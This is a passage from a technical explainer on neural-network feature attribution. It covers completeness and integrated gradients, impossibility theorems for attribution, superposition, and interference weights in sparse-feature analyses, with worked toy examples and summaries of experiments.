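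Integrated gradients is complete relative to the zero baseline, but it is wrong for all three units. No attribution that is complete relative to that baseline could match all three effects, because the effects add up to 2.5 while the feature rises by 3 from the baseline.

The effects don't add up because the units interact. For example, silencing the first unit changes the value by −5, and silencing the third changes it by +5. If these effects were additive, silencing both would change nothing, but it raises the value by 1. We therefore have to choose between attributions that add up and attributions that match the effects of removing single units. Dhamdhere and colleagues found a similar conflict in GoogLeNet, where gradient times activation predicted the effect of removing one filter better than their complete method did.

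### Completeness for parts of an attribution

Haddad and colleagues ask for more than a correct total. They call an attribution locally complete for a region of an image if the region's attributions add up to the model's response when only that region is visible. The response is the class probability minus its value for a black image. If $m_i$ is 1 for visible pixels and 0 for blacked-out ones, the error for a region is

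$$r(x^m) - \sum_i m_i\, a_i ,$$

where $x^m$ is the masked image, $r$ the response and $a_i$ the attribution of pixel $i$. When every pixel is visible, a zero error is the same as ordinary completeness.

In our network, we can keep some units and set the others to zero. The response is then the feature's value minus 1.2, its value when all three units are zero. The table compares integrated gradients, $(4, 3, -4)$, with a flat attribution of $(1, 1, 1)$:

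| Units kept | Response | Sum from integrated gradients | Sum from flat attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | −2.5 | −4 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| All | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Average size of error** | | 0.71 | 3 |

Both attributions have the correct total, but the flat one is much worse for parts of the layer. No attribution fits every row, because the first three rows require shares of 4, 4 and −2.5, which add up to 5.5.

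Haddad and colleagues therefore look for a compromise. Their method, SLOC, runs the model on many randomly masked copies of an image. It then adjusts the attributions over 500 steps to reduce the squared errors, each divided by the number of visible pixels. It also penalises large attributions and abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. If we minimise only the errors for our network, we get about $(4.08, 3.25, -3.58)$. These attributions fit the masked inputs better, but they add up to 3.75 rather than the feature's exact value.

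SLOC did well on tests that add or remove an image's pixels in order of attribution. One score is the difference between the areas under the two resulting probability curves, and higher is better. On ImageNet, SLOC scored 51.4 for DenseNet201, compared with 46.7 for the best competing method and 32.9 for integrated gradients. For a small image transformer, it scored 54.0, compared with 42.0 for the best competing method.

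These tests favour SLOC because they mask images, and SLOC fits its attributions to the model's responses to masked images. The FunnyBirds benchmark is less similar to SLOC's procedure, since it removes whole body parts from pictures of birds and uses models trained on such pictures. SLOC's lead was smaller there, at 0.78 against 0.73 for ResNet-50 and 0.88 against 0.87 for an image transformer. SLOC's attributions overlapped less with human outlines of objects than the best method's did (0.56 against 0.66), but this matters less because a model may rely on only part of an object.

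### When complete methods do no better than guessing

People often use an attribution to predict what happens if an input changes a little. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can fail entirely at this.

Two functions of one input show the problem:

$$f_A(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1), \qquad f_B(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1) .$$

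$f_A$ and $f_B$ both equal 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 2$. With a zero baseline, any complete method must therefore give $x$ an attribution of 1 in both cases. But at $x = 2$, increasing the input raises $f_A$ and lowers $f_B$. The attribution equals the total change from the baseline, so it can't show whether the function is increasing or decreasing at $x = 2$.

The proof generalises this example. For any behaviour near the current input and any attribution value, we can build a model that has both by changing the function farther from that input. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near the input and still have the same attribution.

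The theorem concerns a user who must decide between two possible local behaviours from the attribution alone. Let the specificity be the lowest probability of choosing the first behaviour when it is correct, across all models in the class that behave that way. Let the sensitivity be the corresponding probability for the second behaviour. Then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1 ,$$

and a coin toss already achieves 1.

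The theorem has two main assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline has some weight outside the range of changes we are asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either local behaviour with a range of piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this condition.

The theorem doesn't cover linear models, which don't meet its second assumption, and most attribution methods recover these models' behaviour correctly. It doesn't cover plain gradients either. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one can always use the gradient to determine whether a model is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in an input, while complete and linear methods can fail at this.

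The theorem doesn't cover $S$ either. $S$ isn't complete in networks with biases, so it doesn't meet the theorem's condition on the method. In the example, gradient times input gives 2 for $f_A$ and −2 for $f_B$, which are the right signs, but both functions have a value of 1. $S$ is complete in networks without biases, but those networks aren't rich enough for the theorem. For positive $x$, a bias-free ReLU network with one input can compute only a straight line through the origin, so it can't represent $f_A$ or $f_B$.

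The result is also about the worst case in a class of models, and training might not produce such models. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods were close to guessing on images. The image tests changed single pixels, so they may be a poor guide to units in a hidden layer, which can have much larger effects.

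Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then querying the model. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and we want to detect whether a 5% change in one input can change the output by 1%. By their formula, five random queries detect such an effect at least 92% of the time, with no false alarms. Testing ten inputs jointly takes roughly 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90%.

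### Inferring attributions from observed activations

Another problem arises when researchers look for important features by correlating activations with a model's output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that these correlations can be compatible with any effect of intervening on a feature, for example by setting it to zero.

For example, suppose we observe two prompts. On the first, two units have activations (1, 1) and the output is 2. On the second, the activations are (3, 1) and the output is 6. Both of these functions fit:

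$$f = 2h_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad f = 2h_1 + 10\,(h_2 - 1) .$$

Silencing the second unit has no effect if the first is correct, but lowers the output by 10 if the second is correct. The data can't distinguish between them because $h_2$ was 1 on both prompts. More generally, the data leave an intervention's attribution, meaning its first-order effect, completely undetermined whenever the average intervention moves the activations in a direction outside those along which the observed activations vary.

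The theorem assumes that adding a linear function and a constant to one possible model always gives another possible model. We can avoid the problem by restricting which models are possible, for instance if we know that the second unit has no influence. Assuming that the model is smooth doesn't help, because the added linear function has no curvature. If we have the network itself, we can compute the gradient with one backward pass per prompt instead of inferring the network's behaviour from activations, so $S$ avoids this problem.

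Guo and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, each with a sparse autoencoder. They predicted the effect of silencing a feature by multiplying its activation by the gradient and changing the sign, which gives $-S_i$ with a log-probability as the target. Among features whose removal had an effect, this prediction had the correct sign in 91–97% of cases. Predictions from a linear regression of the output on the feature's activation at the last token were correct in 17–35%. The comparison puts the regression at a disadvantage, because many of the features never fired at the last token, and the regression's prediction of no effect for them counted as an error.

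In one example, Gemma 2 9B completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Silencing the feature that an activation-based method ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while silencing the one it ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403. The gradient came close to predicting both effects, but Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results.

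Gradients can also be inaccurate for large changes. When Guo and colleagues shifted a feature by five times its highest observed activation, the actual effect usually differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half.

### Superposition: conflicts with nothing behind them

An attribution can correctly predict the effect of removing each unit and still mislead us about what is in an image. This happens because of superposition, which *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) defines as a model encoding more features than it has neurons. The feature directions then can't all be perpendicular, so some of them overlap, or interfere.

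Suppose two units have to represent three patterns. Pattern A gives activations of (5, 5), pattern B gives (5, 0) and pattern C gives (0, 5). The next layer can detect them with

$$f_A = h_1 + h_2 - 5, \qquad f_B = h_1 - h_2, \qquad f_C = h_2 - h_1 ,$$

each followed by a ReLU. Every detector returns 5 for its own pattern and 0 for the other two. The scheme fails when B and C appear together, because their activations add up to (5, 5), which is the same as A. It therefore works well only if the patterns are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent.

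When an image contains only pattern A, the attributions to $f_B$ are 5 and −5. They add up to the feature's value of 0, and removing either unit has exactly the predicted effect. The image has nothing to do with B, and the attributions oppose each other only because A and B share a unit, yet they look like strong evidence both for and against B.

#### Toy networks

Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to see whether this happens in practice. They trained one set to compute the absolute values of six independent inputs that were zero 99% of the time. An exact solution needs two hidden ReLU units per input, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. They tried 12, 10, 8 and 6 hidden units and kept the best of 1,000 training runs for each width.

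They then switched on one input at a time, with a value of 1 or −1, and computed the attributions from the hidden layer to all six outputs. With 12 hidden units, each input excited its own output, and all the other attributions were zero. In the narrower networks, the inputs also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs. These networks still worked on single inputs because excitation exceeded inhibition only for the correct output. Their errors increased with the number of active inputs, as in our example when B and C appear together.

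A second set of networks computed XOR for six pairs of inputs, where the output is 1 if exactly one of the pair is on. Here cancellation has a real purpose. One exact solution for a pair is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) .$$

When both inputs are on, the first term contributes 2 and the second −2, so the output is 0. Without this inhibition, the network would compute OR instead of XOR. Hamblin and colleagues saw this useful conflict in the network with 12 hidden units. In the narrower networks, unrelated pairs also produced large excitation and inhibition.

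The same pattern of attributions can mean that the image contains evidence both for and against a feature, or that the network has stored something unrelated in the same units. Negative weights are necessary in both cases, but they help us understand what the feature is about only in the first. We know which inputs are relevant in the toy networks, but not in a real image classifier.

### The same images for many features

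To look for superposition in InceptionV1, Hamblin and colleagues reasoned that an image with overlapping features should have large attributions for many features in the next layer. For each of $n$ features they selected $m$ images, $X_i$, and measured how much the selections differed:

$$U = \frac{\left|\, X_1 \cup \dots \cup X_n \right|}{n\,m} .$$

The numerator counts the different images selected. With 20 features and 100 images per feature, $U$ is 1 if all 2,000 images are different, and 0.05 if every feature has the same 100.

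$U$ was close to 1 throughout the network when they selected the images that most strongly activate each feature, but it fell substantially in the deeper layers when they selected the images with the largest attributions. This was true for both single units and directions found by clustering. The fall was somewhat smaller when they measured the size of the attribution vector with the $L^2$ norm instead of the $L^1$ norm.

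Images that were in the top 100 for at least 15 of the 20 features tended to show one clear subject, such as a dog's face, a bird or an emergency vehicle. Hamblin and colleagues take this as support for superposition, since an image with one subject is less likely to have large attributions merely because it contains many different features.

There are other possible explanations. Attributions are proportional to activations, so an image that activates the earlier layer strongly will tend to have large attributions for every feature. We could check this by dividing the size of each attribution vector by the size of the activations. Dogs may also be relevant to many features, since more than a hundred of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds. We would expect $U$ to drop if there were superposition, but we can't tell from the drop which attributions superposition caused.

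Early layers also have superposition, though Hamblin and colleagues expected less of it there because simple features such as edges are rarely absent. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found additional curve detectors that no single unit represents.

### Do sparse features solve the problem?

Hamblin and colleagues suggest separating the overlapping features first, as researchers do in language models by using sparse autoencoders. In our example, an ideal autoencoder would replace the activations (5, 5) with a single active feature, A. Its attribution to $f_B$ would be the sum of the two unit attributions, $5 - 5 = 0$, and the false conflict would disappear.

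This works perfectly only if the cancellation is exact. If pattern A instead gives activations of (5, 4), its attribution to $f_B$ is 1, even though A and $f_B$ are unrelated. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such leftovers interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They argue that when the features in two layers are in superposition, the weights between them are too, so some false connections remain even if we find exactly the right features. Avoiding these weights was a main reason for using attribution graphs, which cover one prompt at a time.

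A year later, Turner, Wu and Batson found interference weights in a trained transformer (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 2026). The model has one layer and no biases or normalisation, so each logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from the current token and its position, from attention and from the MLP. They replaced the MLP with sparse transcoder features and calculated the weights between all tokens, positions, features and logits.

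In one example, the model has to complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so that weight can only make predictions worse. None of the three contributions ranks the correct token, "E", first, but the model predicts it because all three give it a fairly high score. Even when the sum is exact and the prediction is right, the largest part of a contribution can still be noise.

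Turner and colleagues also found a false conflict of the kind that worries Hamblin and colleagues. One feature fires on line breaks in code, yet its largest positive weights come from token positions. Positions also affect the feature through attention, and the two effects nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount. If we looked at either path alone, we would conclude that position matters much more than it does.

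To find the weights that matter, they estimated how much each one changes the model's output probabilities. Removing the 70% of weights with the smallest effects raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, compared with a final training loss of about 3.33. The remaining model still wasn't simple, because the calculation had expanded 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights improved predictions on average, and helpful and harmful weights were mixed among those with moderate effects.

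*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tested several attribution methods on a toy model based on the one by Olah and colleagues. Its own method separated useful weights from interference so well that removing the lowest-ranked weights reduced the loss below that of the original model. The other methods had difficulty separating the two.

It's also uncertain whether sparse autoencoders find the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which part of the network stayed at its random starting values. The partly random versions scored only 3–8% lower at predicting a property of the text from five features.

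If features overlap, the attribution may not be unique. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) points out that several sparse combinations of overlapping features can produce the same activations. In our example, (5, 5) could be A alone, or B and C together. The first reading gives $f_B$ a single attribution of 0. The second gives it 5 from B and −5 from C. Both attributions are complete, but only the second shows a conflict. The paper also finds that making features nearly perpendicular makes targeted interventions more reliable.

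However, removing all overlap could discard useful structure. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features tend to occur together, overlap can help a model reconstruct them. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) find that some autoencoder designs reduce the overlap between features that are active together but still let features reinforce one another.

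Sparse features can therefore remove conflicts that arise only because one pattern is spread across several units, but they leave interference between features. To test directly whether superposition caused the drop in deeper layers of image models, one could recompute $U$ with attributions to sparse features instead of units. If it did, $U$ should rise.

### Completeness as an accounting check

Completeness is still useful for finding mistakes and omissions. If the attributions don't add up to the feature's value, something is missing, such as the biases or the output of a normalisation layer that the software failed to freeze. With integrated gradients, a mismatch can also mean that we used too few steps. We can detect these problems with the calculation without knowing what any unit does.

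The check works only if we leave the attributions unscaled, because rescaling them to the correct total hides the error without fixing it. *Causal Integrated Gradients* rightly reports unscaled attributions and measures the remaining error for each example.

Causal claims need evidence beyond a complete attribution. Sarpong and Commey list several misreadings of attributions from published work, including the idea that raising an input by 1 changes the prediction by the input's attribution. In the small network, the first unit's attribution is 4, but raising its activation by 1 increases the feature's value by only 2. Sarpong and Commey also warn that no standard attribution method reveals causes in the outside world without strong assumptions about how the data arose. Causes inside a network are easier to study, because we can change a unit and rerun the later layers. For each image, testing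 every unit in a 500-unit layer takes one run with nothing changed and 500 reruns of the later layers.
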